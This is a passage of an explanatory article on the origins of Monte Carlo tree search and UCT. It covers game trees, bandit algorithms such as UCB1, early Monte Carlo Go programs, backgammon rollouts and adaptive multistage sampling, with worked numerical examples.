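# Monte Carlo tree search and UCT: their origins in Go programs, their use in game-playing AI, and who is credited

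## Game trees, random playouts and the bandit problem

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a method computer programs use to choose moves in games. The program simulates many games from the current position, builds a tree of the positions it reaches, and uses the results so far to decide where to simulate next. The best-known form is UCT ("UCB applied to trees"), which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006. Programmers developed MCTS for the board game Go, and within a few years it raised Go programs from weak to strong amateur play. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016, combined MCTS with neural networks, as did its successors AlphaZero and MuZero.

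It is less clear who deserves the credit. Rémi Coulom named Monte Carlo tree search in 2006, the year UCT was published. Four operations researchers, Chang, Fu, Hu and Marcus, had published an algorithm with a closely related selection rule in 2005, and later papers disagree about whom to cite. Distinguishing these contributions requires some knowledge of how programs searched games before 2006 and of the bandit problem, which involves choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts.

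### Game trees, minimax and alpha-beta

A game tree lays out every way a game can continue. The root is the current position, each branch is a legal move, and each node is the position that the move produces. The leaves are finished games, each with a result. Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues (2012), in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, draw a tree for a game only three moves long: Black moves, White replies, Black moves again, and the game ends with a score that Black wants high and White wants low. Each player has two choices at every turn, which makes eight endings. With Black's first moves labelled A and B, and White's replies x and y, the tree looks like this:

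| Black's first move | White's reply | Endings open to Black | Black's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | +7, +3 | +7 |
| A | y | −4, −2 | −2 |
| B | x | +5, +9 | +9 |
| B | y | −6, −4 | −4 |

Minimax search works backwards from the endings. The last column gives Black's choice on the final move. One move earlier, White picks the reply that leaves Black worst off. That reply is y in both cases, so A is worth −2 and B is worth −4. Black therefore plays A, and the minimax value of the root, which is the result when both sides play perfectly, is −2. The +9 under B is irrelevant because White will not allow it.

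Alpha-beta search finds the same value but skips branches that cannot change it. Suppose the program has found that A is worth −2 and now searches B, starting with reply y. The endings there are −6 and −4, so B is worth at most −4 to Black, whatever lies under x, and the program can skip the two remaining endings. If it had started with x, it would have found the +9 and had to continue searching. Alpha-beta evaluates all eight endings in the table's order, but only five if the best move comes first at every node.

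Donald Knuth proved how large the saving can be, in a theorem that *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Decision in Computer Chess* (2011) restates. With b moves in every position and a search d moves deep, alpha-beta in its best case examines b^⌊d/2⌋ + b^⌈d/2⌉ − 1 final positions, where the brackets round down and up. For the small tree that is 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. Plain minimax examines b^d, so alpha-beta's best case is roughly the square root of that number. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the example of a thousand positions instead of a million. With the same effort, a program can then search almost twice as deep, provided it can guess good moves well enough to try them first.

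### Why chess yielded and Go did not

No program can search chess to the end of the game, so chess programs stop some moves ahead and apply an evaluation function, a formula that estimates which player has the better position. A count of the remaining pieces, with some refinements, works well in chess, and searching deeper with it produces stronger play. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used alpha-beta search in this way.

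Go was difficult for computer programs. Its players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to enclose more territory than the opponent. In August 2006 the Taipei Times (2006) put the best program at about 9 kyu, the level of an average club player. An opponent who knew the programs' weaknesses could do far better against them than that rank suggests. Bouzy and Cazenave (2001), in *Computer Go*, report that Martin Müller, a researcher and strong amateur, beat Many Faces of Go, one of the leading programs, after giving it a head start of 29 stones.

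Size is the obvious explanation. Gelly and colleagues give Go about 200 legal moves per turn and about 300 turns per game, compared with 37 and 57 for chess. By Knuth's formula, even with perfect move ordering, a search six moves deep examines about 100,000 positions at that depth in chess and 16 million in Go.

But size alone cannot explain why programs played Go badly. Bouzy and Cazenave pointed out that Go on a 9 by 9 board has about 10⁴⁰ possible positions, fewer than the 10⁵⁰ they give for chess, yet programs were still far weaker than people on the small board. They rejected the explanation that few programmers had worked on 9 by 9 Go, and blamed the evaluation function instead. They had no experiment that separated the two explanations, but other Go programmers described the same obstacle. Keh-Hsun Chen wrote in a 2002 ICGA Journal editorial that nobody had developed a reasonably good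 evaluation for complex Go positions, and that this, together with the number of moves, made chess-style look-ahead "powerless".

Go positions are hard to evaluate because a stone's value depends on whether its group will live or be captured, which may depend on stones across the board or moves far in the future. Even for a single position, Bouzy and Cazenave's program Indigo ran small searches inside its evaluation to find out which stones were connected. Müller, in *Counting the Score*, called full-board evaluation complicated and slow. He added that many good moves barely change the territory count, and that a necessary defensive move can even appear to lower it, so a program that relies on the count will not play them.

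A program can easily evaluate a Go position once the board is completely filled in, because it need only count the points that each colour occupies or surrounds. Human players can see who owns what long before then, and Bouzy and Cazenave estimated that they stop after about 250 moves on the full-size board, whereas a program that relies on the simple count must continue to about move 720. No tree search reaches that far, but a program can easily play out a single line of moves to that point.

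### Playouts

A playout, also called a rollout, is a simulated game from a given position to the end. Both sides choose their moves by a fast rule, the simplest being to pick a legal move at random. The program runs many playouts, scores the final position of each, and averages the scores to estimate the value of the given position. To compare moves, it records how many playouts began with each move and the total reward from those playouts. The move's estimated value is the total reward divided by the number of playouts.

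Playouts are random because, as Gelly and colleagues point out, a fixed rule of play produces the same game every time from the same position, so one mistake in the rule corrupts the estimate completely. Random variation spreads such errors out. It also separates positions that are easy to win from those where only one narrow line of play wins, which is useful against opponents who make mistakes. If the program records only wins and losses, the average estimates the chance of winning. Müller had argued that a Go program needs this estimate because a player should defend when ahead and gamble when behind, and a program that maximises its expected score cannot get both right.

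A playout average can differ from the minimax value. In the small tree above, random play after A leads to +7, +3, −4 or −2 with equal probability, an average of +1. Random play after B leads to +5, +9, −6 or −4, also an average of +1. More playouts will not help, because the two moves are equal against an opponent who replies at random and differ only against one who finds y. To detect the difference, the program has to simulate y more often once its simulations show that y is good for White, which requires keeping statistics for White's replies as well as for Black's first moves.

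Playouts are also noisy. A win rate near one half, estimated from 100 playouts, has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and reducing that to half a point takes 10,000 playouts. Giving 10,000 playouts to each of 200 legal moves requires two million games, most of them for moves that looked hopeless after the first few dozen.

### Markov decision processes

Part of the history of MCTS lies outside games, in the study of Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP models repeated choice. In each state, the decision-maker picks an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state, which may depend on chance. For example, a shopkeeper who decides every week how much stock to order faces an MDP in which the state is the stock on the shelf and customer demand is the element of chance. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not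 on what came before.

The value of a state, with a fixed number of decisions left, follows from the values one step later:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and p(s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum averages over the possible next states. Minimax has the same structure, except that it takes the minimum over the opponent's moves instead of an average. A method for searching one kind of tree may therefore work on the other, although a proof for one does not automatically carry over.

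### The bandit problem and UCB1

The multi-armed bandit problem is a classical problem in statistics about how to divide a limited number of trials among uncertain options. A gambler faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", each with its own unknown average payoff. Playing a poor machine costs money, but the gambler can learn which machines are poor only by playing them, and a good one may start with a run of bad luck. The gambler can exploit the machine that looks best so far or explore the others to find out whether it really is the best. The usual measure of failure is regret, the expected amount lost over n plays compared with playing the best machine every time.

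Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that, under mild assumptions, regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of n. Simple strategies do worse. A gambler who plays the apparent best machine but picks one at random a fixed 10% of the time keeps wasting the same share of plays, so regret grows in proportion to n.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave a rule that achieves logarithmic growth and takes one line to state. It is UCB1, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". Play every machine once; after that, always play the machine i with the highest score

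(average reward of i) + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where n is the total number of plays so far, nᵢ is the number of plays on machine i, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as a machine accumulates plays, and creeps up for machines that the gambler neglects.

Suppose a program is choosing among three moves and has run 20 playouts:

| Move | Wins / playouts | Average | Bonus | Score |
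|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 / 10 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| Second | 4 / 7 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| Third | 1 / 3 | 0.33 | 1.41 | 1.75 |

UCB1 picks the third move, which has the worst record and the fewest trials. If that playout is a loss, the third move's score drops to 1.48 and UCB1 picks the second move next. If it is a win, UCB1 picks the third move again.

The size of the bonus comes from a standard inequality about averages, the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound. For a given number of plays, the probability that a machine's true average lies above its score is at most 1/n⁴, or one in 160,000 when n is 20. So a machine with a low score is very probably a poor one. Auer and colleagues used this to prove that the expected number of plays on an inferior machine is at most 8 ln n / Δ² plus a small constant, where Δ is the gap between its true average and the best one. If two machines pay out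 90% and 60% of the time, the expected number of times UCB1 plays the worse one in 100,000 plays is at most about 1,030. For 55% and 45%, the limit rises to about 9,200, because it takes more plays to tell which of two similar machines is better.

Auer and colleagues also tested UCB1-Tuned, a variant that scales the bonus by the observed variability of each machine's rewards. It did substantially better in nearly all their experiments, though they could not prove a bound for it. They derived UCB1 itself from a family of rules that Agrawal published in 1995, and Cesa-Bianchi puts Agrawal's name beside the formula in his lecture slides, *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*.

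The proof assumes that a slot machine's expected payoff stays the same from play to play. This assumption fails for a move in a game tree, because the move's average result changes as the program finds better replies deeper in the tree.

### One iteration of Monte Carlo tree search

MCTS starts with a tree that holds little more than the current position and repeats four steps until time runs out. In selection, the program walks down from the root, choosing a move at each node by a rule that weighs the results so far, until it reaches the edge of the stored tree. In expansion, it adds one or more new positions there, usually just one. In simulation, it runs a playout from the new position to the end of the game. In backup, it carries the result back up the path and updates the visit count and estimated value at every node. Later iterations use these updated statistics to select moves, so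 the tree grows deeper where moves do well. When time runs out, the program uses the statistics at the root to choose its move, commonly the one with the most visits.

These components have different origins. Playout evaluation judges a position by simulated games and can work without a tree. Incremental growth adds positions to the tree one simulation at a time, whereas alpha-beta searches to a set depth. Many selection rules can guide this growth, including UCB1. The backup rule can also vary. A node may pass up the average of its results, the value of its best move, or something in between. Learned guidance, in which neural networks suggest moves and estimate results, came last and eventually replaced the random playout.

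## Random playouts as evaluation, 1987 to 2005

Playout evaluation is the oldest component of MCTS. Between 1987 and 2005 programmers used it in Othello, backgammon and Go, mostly to compare the moves available in the current position. The few who tried to search deeper with it had mixed results.

### Abramson's expected-outcome model

In his 1987 Columbia University doctoral thesis, *The Expected-Outcome Model of Two-Player Games*, Bruce Abramson complained that nobody had properly defined what an evaluation function is supposed to estimate. He proposed defining the value of a position, in any game, as the average result if both sides play at random from there. A program can calculate this value exactly by multiplying the result of each possible ending by the probability that random play reaches it, then adding the products.

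Abramson and Korf (1987), in *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions*, defended the seemingly strange assumption of random play. They argued that a program applies its evaluation function only where its search stops, and there it knows nothing about the moves to come. They added that a strong position should be easier to win than a weak one for any player, including a random one. They wrote that experiments would have to determine whether this was useful in practice.

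Abramson began with games small enough to solve. For each position, he compared the true minimax choice with the move that had the best expected outcome and with the move chosen by a published evaluation function. In tic-tac-toe, that function counted the lines still open to each player. In Othello, where players capture lines of enemy discs by enclosing them, it gave each square a fixed weight, with corners worth the most.

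| Game | Positions where an error was possible | Errors by the published function | Errors by expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, 3×3 | 35,859 | 4,384 | 676 |
| Othello, 4×4 | 6,632 | 3,396 | 1,632 |

Full-size Othello is too large for exact values to be computed, so Abramson estimated them from random games. A version that played at most 256 random games per position performed about as well as the weighted-squares function, with 189 wins, 191 losses and 20 draws. A more careful version, with up to 1,024 random games per position, won 48 games out of 50. It often needed an hour for a move, while its opponent never took more than two seconds. Neither player looked ahead, and Abramson admitted that this and the difference in time made the contest unrealistic. The match showed that random games provide information about a position, but it didn't show that they were the best use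 of the computing time.

Abramson's chess experiment exposed a weakness in evaluation by random playouts. He estimated each piece's value from its effect on the results of random games. Knights, bishops, rooks and queens came out close to their conventional values of 3, 3, 5 and 9, but pawns came out at 4 instead of 1, probably because random players do little to stop them from crossing the board and becoming queens. When he removed pawns that reached the far side, the estimated value of a pawn fell below a knight's.

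He also suggested a remedy in which the first batch of random games is used to estimate which moves are good, those moves are made more likely in the next batch, and the process repeats, but he did not test it. Abramson (1990) brought the model to a wider audience in a journal article that later Go programmers took as their starting point.

### Gobble and the all-moves-as-first heuristic

The physicist Bernd Brügmann wrote the first Go program based on random games, Gobble, and described it in *Monte Carlo Go* (1993). Beyond the rules, the program's only Go knowledge was not to fill its own eyes, the empty points inside a group that protect it from capture. A group with two eyes is safe, and a random player that fills them never builds a safe group, so its games may never end.

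Brügmann took his method from simulated annealing, an optimisation technique modelled on the slow cooling of metal. A program that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a mediocre solution. Simulated annealing therefore accepts some changes that make the solution worse, frequently at first and less often as a parameter called the temperature falls.

Gobble applied this to the order in which each player would like to make its moves:

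1. Each player has a list of moves, ranked by their average results so far.
2. Before a playout, the program goes down each list and swaps neighbouring moves with a certain probability.
3. Both players follow their lists, skipping any move that is illegal.
4. The program scores the final position, updates the averages and sorts the lists again.

The swap probability falls steadily to zero, so the early playouts are varied and the last ones follow the ranking. Gobble then plays the top-ranked move.

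Brügmann could afford only a few hundred playouts per move, which took about a minute on his PC. He stretched them by crediting a move with the result of every playout in which the player made it, whether early or late. Bouzy and Helmstetter later named this the all-moves-as-first heuristic, or AMAF. Suppose that four points are empty, Black is to move, and the program has run one playout for each first move:

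| Black | White | Black | White | Score for Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | D | +6 |
| B | A | D | C | −4 |
| C | D | B | A | +2 |
| D | C | A | B | 0 |

If the program counts only first moves, it has one result for each move, and A looks best at +6. With AMAF, it also credits Black's later moves. Black played A in the first and last playouts, so A averages +3. C averages +4, B −1 and D −2. Each estimate now uses two playouts instead of one, and C looks best. Crediting later moves is justified because Black could have played C first and A later and reached the same final position, provided that there were no captures along the way. On a real board, AMAF reduces the number of playouts needed by much more, because each player occupies about half the points in every playout.

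Gobble's playouts from an empty 9 by 9 board correctly rated moves near the centre above moves at the edge. Brügmann tested the program in twenty games against a version of Many Faces of Go rated at 16 kyu, and Gobble needed a three-stone head start to have a chance. Running a separate set of playouts after each of its four best candidate moves made it about one stone stronger. Brügmann put this version at about 25 kyu, better than a human beginner, who is typically at 30 to 35 kyu after a few games. Twenty games give only a rough rating, but the result was remarkable for a program with almost no knowledge of Go.

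Brügmann saw that some moves are good only as answers to particular other moves, which a single ranked list cannot show. He proposed keeping separate averages for a move depending on the move before it, then on the previous two moves, and so on. He noted that with enough levels, the method becomes equivalent to an exhaustive tree search. He postponed the idea because each extra level spreads the same few hundred playouts over many more averages.

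### Rollouts in backgammon

Backgammon suits simulation because the dice already make each game different. Unlike Go, it also had a good evaluation function. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon had learned one by playing against itself, and its neural network played at a strong advanced level without looking ahead.

In *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy*, Galperin (1994) reported that rollouts could make a learned player much stronger. For every legal move, the program played many games to the end, using the learned function to choose both sides' moves, and then picked the move that won most often. This version beat the original 75% of the time.

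Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, tested the method more fully, on an IBM supercomputer. They gave rollouts to three simple networks and measured each one's average result against TD-Gammon, in points per game:

| Network | Without rollouts | With rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Board position only | −0.52 | −0.01 |
| The same, weakened with random noise | −0.65 | −0.02 |
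| Board position and a few expert features | −0.32 | +0.04 |

The weakened network played like a human beginner, but with rollouts it matched TD-Gammon, taking 5 seconds per move on 32 processors. Rollouts helped even a player that moved at random, cutting its average loss per decision from 0.33 to 0.13 points. That was still ten times the loss of the simple networks with rollouts, so the quality of the simulated play mattered a great deal.

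Candidate moves in backgammon often differ by only 0.01 points, and telling them apart takes 10,000 or more games for each move. Tesauro and Galperin also found two ways to save time. One was to have the program check its statistics as it played and drop any move that was very unlikely to be best, which reduced the total from hundreds of thousands of games to tens of thousands.

Tesauro and Galperin also cut rollouts short after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's estimate of the position reached. With truncated rollouts, TD-Gammon's average loss fell from 0.0120 to 0.0018 points per decision. They estimated that the best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006. They warned that the results may have been biased in TD-Gammon's favor because it had produced the data for grading these decisions, but a smaller network reached a loss of 0.0032.

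Go programmers could not copy this directly, because they had nothing like TD-Gammon's network to choose the simulated moves or to estimate the result without playing the game to the end.

### Olga and Oleg

Ten years after Gobble, the French researchers Bruno Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter returned to its ideas with much faster computers. Bouzy's program, Olga, played 7,000 random 9 by 9 games per second, and Helmstetter's, Oleg, played 10,000. They started from Abramson's method and tested possible improvements one at a time, mostly in matches of 100 games, and presented the work in 2003 in *Developments on Monte Carlo Go*. The average score of a 100-game match has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

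In its plain form, Abramson's method took more than two hours for a 9 by 9 game. Olga saved time by progressive pruning, a rule close to Tesauro and Galperin's. After 100 playouts per move, the program calculates a range for each move,

average ± r × (standard error of the average)

and drops a move when the top of its range falls below the bottom of another's. A small r makes the program fast and careless. With r = 1 a game took 10 minutes. With r = 8 it took 150 minutes, and Olga scored 9 points more per game.

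AMAF was faster still, at 5 minutes a game, but weaker. With AMAF, Olga lost by 13.7 points to the plain method and by 4 to progressive pruning. Bouzy and Helmstetter explained that AMAF treats a move the same whether it is played now or twenty moves later, though a move that captures stones now may be pointless by then. They also explained that AMAF compares the playouts in which Black takes a point with those in which White takes it, so it can overrate a point that is useless to Black but valuable to White.

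Simulated annealing turned out to be unnecessary. Oleg scored about 8 points more when its playouts favoured moves with good results so far than when every move was equally likely. Gradually lowering the temperature, as Gobble had done, added only 1.6 points over the best fixed temperature, a difference within the margin of error.

Playouts that begin after a single move may overrate a threat that works only if the opponent ignores it. Bouzy and Helmstetter therefore tried searching two moves deep. They started playouts after every pair of a move and a reply, and gave each move the value of the opponent's best reply. They expected stronger play, but with this search Olga lost to its ordinary version by 2.1 points and Oleg lost to its own by 2.4. They called the results "deceptive", apparently meaning disappointing.

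Their main explanation is statistical. If eleven moves are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, the highest estimate will on average be 1.6 points too high and the lowest 1.6 points too low. Minimax selects the lowest estimate among the replies and then the highest among the moves, so it favours errors at both levels.

Searching two moves deep multiplied the computation and brought no visible gain, but the experiment does not prove that it is harmful. Both losses are less than two standard errors, and the deeper version of Olga also used AMAF to save time, which had lost points in the earlier test.

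On the 9 by 9 board, both programs were about as strong as Indigo, Bouzy's older program, which relied on extensive Go knowledge. They lost to another knowledge-based program, GNU Go, by more than 30 points. In *Associating domain-dependent knowledge and Monte Carlo approaches within a go program*, Bouzy then made the simulated moves less random by giving higher probabilities to captures and to moves that fitted 3 by 3 patterns. Olga with these playouts beat Olga with uniformly random ones by 8 points on the 9 by 9 board and by 100 on the full board. When Bouzy also used Indigo to preselect ten candidate moves, the deficit against GNU Go on the 9 by 9 board shrank to 5 points.

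### Bouzy's staged tree search

*Associating Shallow and Selective Global Tree Search with Monte Carlo* (Bouzy 2004) describes a program that combined playouts with tree search, deepening the tree in stages. At each stage it ran playouts from the positions at the edge of the tree and applied minimax and progressive pruning to the positions above. It then extended the remaining lines by another move, and stopped when one move at the root had proved better than the rest. Because pruning had removed most of the branches, the program could look further ahead than a search of every pair of moves. Indigo used this method on the 9 by 9 board at the 2003 Computer Olympiad in Graz.

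The cuts were permanent, and Rémi Coulom, whose program Crazy Stone later played against Indigo, objected in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2007) that inaccurate estimates could lead such a search to prune a good move. He made the same objection to a selective search by Juillé, who had applied a similar method to solitaire and other problems with a single decision-maker.

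One danger is that the program drops a good move because of bad luck. Playout scores on the 9 by 9 board have a standard deviation of about 35 points, so the average of 100 playouts has a standard error of 3.5. With r = 1, Olga's usual setting, the program drops a move that falls 7 points behind any other. If two moves are equally good, this happens by chance in about 8% of comparisons, and the program compares each move with dozens of others.

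The program can also cut a good move because random playouts rarely find the right continuation, and more playouts at the same stage do not fix this. Suppose a sacrifice wins only if Black continues with one particular move out of ten. Random playouts choose that move a tenth of the time, so the sacrifice looks bad and the program cuts it. A deeper stage would have revealed the winning continuation, but by then the sacrifice is no longer in the tree. Bouzy and Helmstetter had described a "soft" form of pruning, in which a move can return if the estimates change, but used the "hard" form in their experiments.

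### Objective Monte Carlo

In 2006, Chaslot, Saito and colleagues, a group at Maastricht that worked with Bouzy, removed the cuts altogether. *Monte Carlo Strategies for Computer Go* proposed their method, called Objective Monte Carlo. For each move, the program estimates the probability that the move's true value is higher than the current best average, and it simulates the move more often when that probability is higher. It rarely simulates moves that look poor, but it never rules them out.

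The same probabilities determine the value that a position passes up the tree. Each move's average counts in proportion to its number of playouts and to its probability of being better than the current best. Suppose that two moves average 10 and 7 points, with equal numbers of playouts and a standard deviation of 40 points per playout:

| Playouts per move | Chance of simulating the weaker move next | Value passed up |
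|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 31% | 9.1 |
| 1,600 | 0.3% | 10.0 |

The position's value starts close to the plain average of 8.5 and approaches the value of the best move, as in minimax, as the number of playouts grows. This addresses the problem in Olga and Oleg, because the program does not rely on the highest estimate until enough playouts support it.

Chaslot and colleagues tested Objective Monte Carlo on 100 positions from human games. They took the result of 200,000 playouts per move as the correct value and measured how quickly each method approached it. Objective Monte Carlo approached that value faster than progressive pruning or simulated annealing, and its way of passing values up the tree was more accurate than minimax at every number of playouts they tried. These tests did not measure playing strength.

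The design came very close to adaptive tree search. It used the results so far to choose the next simulation, pruned nothing and had a backup rule suited to noisy estimates. Chaslot and colleagues pointed out that a program could apply it at every position in a tree, and that their computer could store 500,000 positions. But they had tested it only one move deep, and left deeper search for future work. Crazy Stone existed by then, and their paper lists it among the current Monte Carlo Go programs.

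### What the playout programs lacked

Faster computers alone would not have closed the gap. Increasing Oleg's playouts from 1,000 to 10,000 per move gained it 12.7 points per game, but increasing them to 100,000 gained only another 3.2. However many playouts Oleg ran, its average still included many replies that no competent opponent would make.

The resulting weakness was tactical. Bouzy described Olga as good at judging the whole board but poor at reading out local fights, where a single correct answer decides the outcome. *Combining Tactical Search and Monte-Carlo in the Game of Go* reports that a program with separate searches for local goals was about 50 points stronger on the 9 by 9 board than standard Monte Carlo.

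None of these programs had an adaptive tree, which the playouts needed to find strong replies. Gobble and Oleg adapted their playouts to earlier results but kept no tree. Bouzy's staged search had a tree but could not return to a move it had pruned.

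## Adaptive multistage sampling: confidence bounds in a sampled tree, 2002 to 2005

Researchers studying Markov decision processes were also building random trees to look ahead. In 2002 three of them used the bandit rule UCB1 to decide which action to sample at every state of such a tree. Their algorithm, adaptive multistage sampling (AMS), never permanently discards an action, so it avoids the fault that Coulom found in Bouzy's staged search. But it works through its tree in a different order from MCTS, and deep searches require a great deal of computation.

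### Sparse sampling

Backward induction is the standard exact method for solving an MDP with a fixed number of decisions. It calculates the value of every state at the last decision, then at the one before, and so on. This takes too long when there are very many states.

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, avoided the problem by planning only for the current state. Their program needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. It then works as follows:

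1. From the current state, sample each of the k actions C times.
2. Do the same from every state reached, until the tree is H steps deep, and give the states at the bottom a value of zero.
3. Work back up. An action is worth its reward plus the average value of its C sampled next states, and a state is worth as much as its best action. Later rewards count for less, by a fixed discount at each step.

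The running time is of order (kC)^H, however many states the problem has. Step 3 needs only the average value of the next states, which a few samples can estimate well even when there are a million possible next states and too few samples to estimate the probability of each.

The proof requires very large samples. Suppose there are two actions, no reward exceeds 1, and each reward counts half as much as one a step earlier. To guarantee a result within 0.1 of the best possible value, the formula requires about 27 million samples of each action at every state, in a tree nine steps deep.

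Kearns and colleagues also proved that any planner with only a simulator needs exponentially many simulator calls on some problems as the number of levels grows. Their example is a tree with two branches at every node and a single reward at a random leaf. With H levels, the planner needs on the order of 2^H calls to find the reward. They suggested ways to reduce the work, such as taking fewer samples deeper in the tree and merging identical states at the same level. They also expected pruning to help, but the basic algorithm samples a hopeless action as often as a promising one.

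### How AMS chooses its samples

Chang, Fu and Marcus (2002), in *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Solving Markov Decision Processes*, replaced this equal allocation with a bandit rule. Hyeong Soo Chang knew sparse sampling well and discusses it in a Purdue University thesis, *On-line sampling-based control for network queueing problems*. According to Fu (2018), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, the group presented the algorithm at Cornell University in April 2002 and submitted it to *Operations Research* in May. The journal published it in January 2005 under the same title, with Jiaqiao Hu as an additional author (Chang, Fu and colleagues, 2005).

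Hu (2006), in *Randomized Search Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes and Global Optimization*, sets out the algorithm in full. Every state that the program reaches gets a budget of N samples, which must be at least the number of actions. To estimate the value of a state, the program does the following:

1. If no decisions remain, return zero.
2. Sample each action once. For each sample, draw a next state from the simulator and run this whole procedure on it to estimate its value. The result of the sample is the immediate reward plus that estimate.
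3. Until the N samples run out, choose each further action by UCB1, counting only the samples taken at this state.
4. Return the average of the actions' estimated values, weighted by how often the program sampled each one.

The weighted average in step 4 equals the plain average of all N results. In the earlier example, where the three moves won 7 of 10 playouts, 4 of 7 and 1 of 3, it would be 12/20, or 0.60, although the best move averages 0.70. As sampling continues, UCB1 gives the best action a growing share of the samples, and the average moves towards that action's value.

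Hu found few earlier attempts to apply bandit theory to MDPs. The closest, by Agrawal and colleagues, treated each complete policy (a rule that fixes the action for every state) as one slot machine. AMS instead treats each action in each state as a slot machine, so it can solve a large problem as many small bandit problems.

### Why the estimate converges

In a game tree, a move's expected payoff changes during the search, which violates the assumption behind UCB1's proof. AMS avoids this problem by evaluating the next state from scratch, with a full budget of N, each time it samples an action. The results for an action are therefore independent and have the same expected value, so the regret bound of Auer and colleagues applies at every state.

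The bound on regret also bounds the error, because regret divided by N is how far the average result falls short of the best action's value. Since regret grows in proportion to ln N, this shortfall shrinks at the rate (ln N)/N. Each further stage adds an error of the same kind, so the 2002 report gives the rate as (H ln N)/N for H stages. The 2005 article omits H because it is constant for a given problem. With a finite budget, the expected estimate is never above the true value and is usually below it, because the average includes samples of inferior actions.

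Increasing N from 100 to 1,000 reduces (ln N)/N from 0.046 to 0.007, but the constant multiplying it can be large. For a single choice between two actions whose values differ by 0.1, the bound on the expected shortfall is 0.55 at 1,000 samples, which is uninformative because the shortfall could not exceed 0.1 even if every sample went to the worse action. At 10,000 samples the bound is 0.07. The theorem shows that AMS converges, but it is a poor guide to how many samples a program needs. It also concerns the expected estimate, so it does not limit how far the estimate from a single run can be from the true value.

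### The cost of looking further ahead

The 2002 report and the 2005 article both give the worst-case running time as of order (|A|N)^H, where |A| is the number of actions. Like sparse sampling, AMS has a cost that does not depend on the number of states but grows exponentially with depth. The bound is higher than the number of samples the procedure actually takes. Each state uses N samples, and each sample leads to another state with its own N, so the total is N + N² + … + N^H. With two actions and 32 samples per state, the numbers are:

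| Decisions ahead (H) | Simulator calls | Worst-case bound, (2 × 32)^H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 64 |
| 2 | 1,056 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 33,824 | 262,144 |
| 5 | 34.6 million | 1.07 billion |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

At a million simulator calls per second, AMS would take about 37 years to look ten decisions ahead. The running time of backward induction grows only in proportion to H, but it also grows with the square of the number of states. AMS is therefore attractive for problems with a great many states and few decisions to look ahead. For problems with no fixed end, Chang and colleagues proposed planning a few steps ahead, taking the first action, and planning again from the resulting state.

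Adaptive multistage sampling is poorly suited to Go. A game lasts hundreds of moves, and with about 200 legal moves in a position, N must be at least 200. Looking three moves ahead then takes at least 8 million samples at the third move alone, as many as the positions an exhaustive search would examine there. Go also has no element of chance, so sampling a move again only leads to the same position. Kearns and colleagues pointed out that sparse sampling becomes ordinary look-ahead search in deterministic problems if it merges identical states.

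### The inventory experiments

Hu reports tests on a small inventory problem. A shop starts with 5 units in stock, has room for 20, and decides how much to order in each of three periods. Demand in each period is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9. The shop pays 1 for every unit left over and a penalty of 1 or 10 for every unit of demand it cannot meet. Placing an order costs 0 or 5. In one version the shop can order only 10 units or none, and in the other it can order any amount that fits. To minimise cost, the program subtracts the exploration bonus and samples the action with the lowest score.

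In preliminary runs, the weighted average converged slowly, so the researchers tried two other rules for the value that a state returns. One returns the estimated cost of the cheapest action. The other, a mixed rule, compares the weighted average with the estimated cost of the most-sampled action and returns the lower of the two. The table gives average estimates over 30 runs, with a penalty of 10 and an order cost of 5:

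| Orders allowed | True minimum cost | Samples per state | Weighted average | Mixed rule | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or none | 31.6 | 4 | 37.5 | 26.9 | 26.4 |
| 10 or none | 31.6 | 32 | 33.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Any amount | 25.8 | 21 | 40.0 | 26.8 | 17.8 |
| Any amount | 25.8 | 35 | 36.9 | 25.5 | 24.7 |

The weighted average is too high because it includes the costs of the bad orders the program tried, which is a serious problem when there are many possible orders. At the starting stock of 5, the shop can order anything from 0 to 15 units, so the program uses 16 of its first 21 samples to try each order once. With a penalty of 1 and free ordering, the weighted average was still 18.8 after 35 samples per state, while the true cost was 7.5.

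Returning the cheapest action's estimate causes the opposite error when samples are few, because the program tends to select an action whose samples happened to be favorable. Bouzy and Helmstetter had blamed the same effect for the poor results of their two-move search in Go. The mixed rule did best overall in the version where the order size could be chosen freely. At 35 samples per state, its estimate was closest to the true cost in three of the four combinations of penalty and order cost.

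The estimates approach the right answer in these tests, but none of the tests compares AMS with equal sampling on the same budget, so they do not measure how much the bandit rule contributes. The problem also did not require AMS. Hu chose it because standard methods could solve it exactly, so their answer could serve as a check on the estimates. With 21 stock levels, two actions and three periods, backward induction takes roughly 2,600 steps, while AMS with 32 samples per state calls the simulator 33,824 times.

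### AMS compared with Monte Carlo tree search

Like the later UCT, AMS applies UCB1 at every state and passes averages up the tree, but it does not grow a tree one simulation at a time.

| | AMS | MCTS |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | Completes a state's budget before returning to the state above | Starts every simulation at the root |
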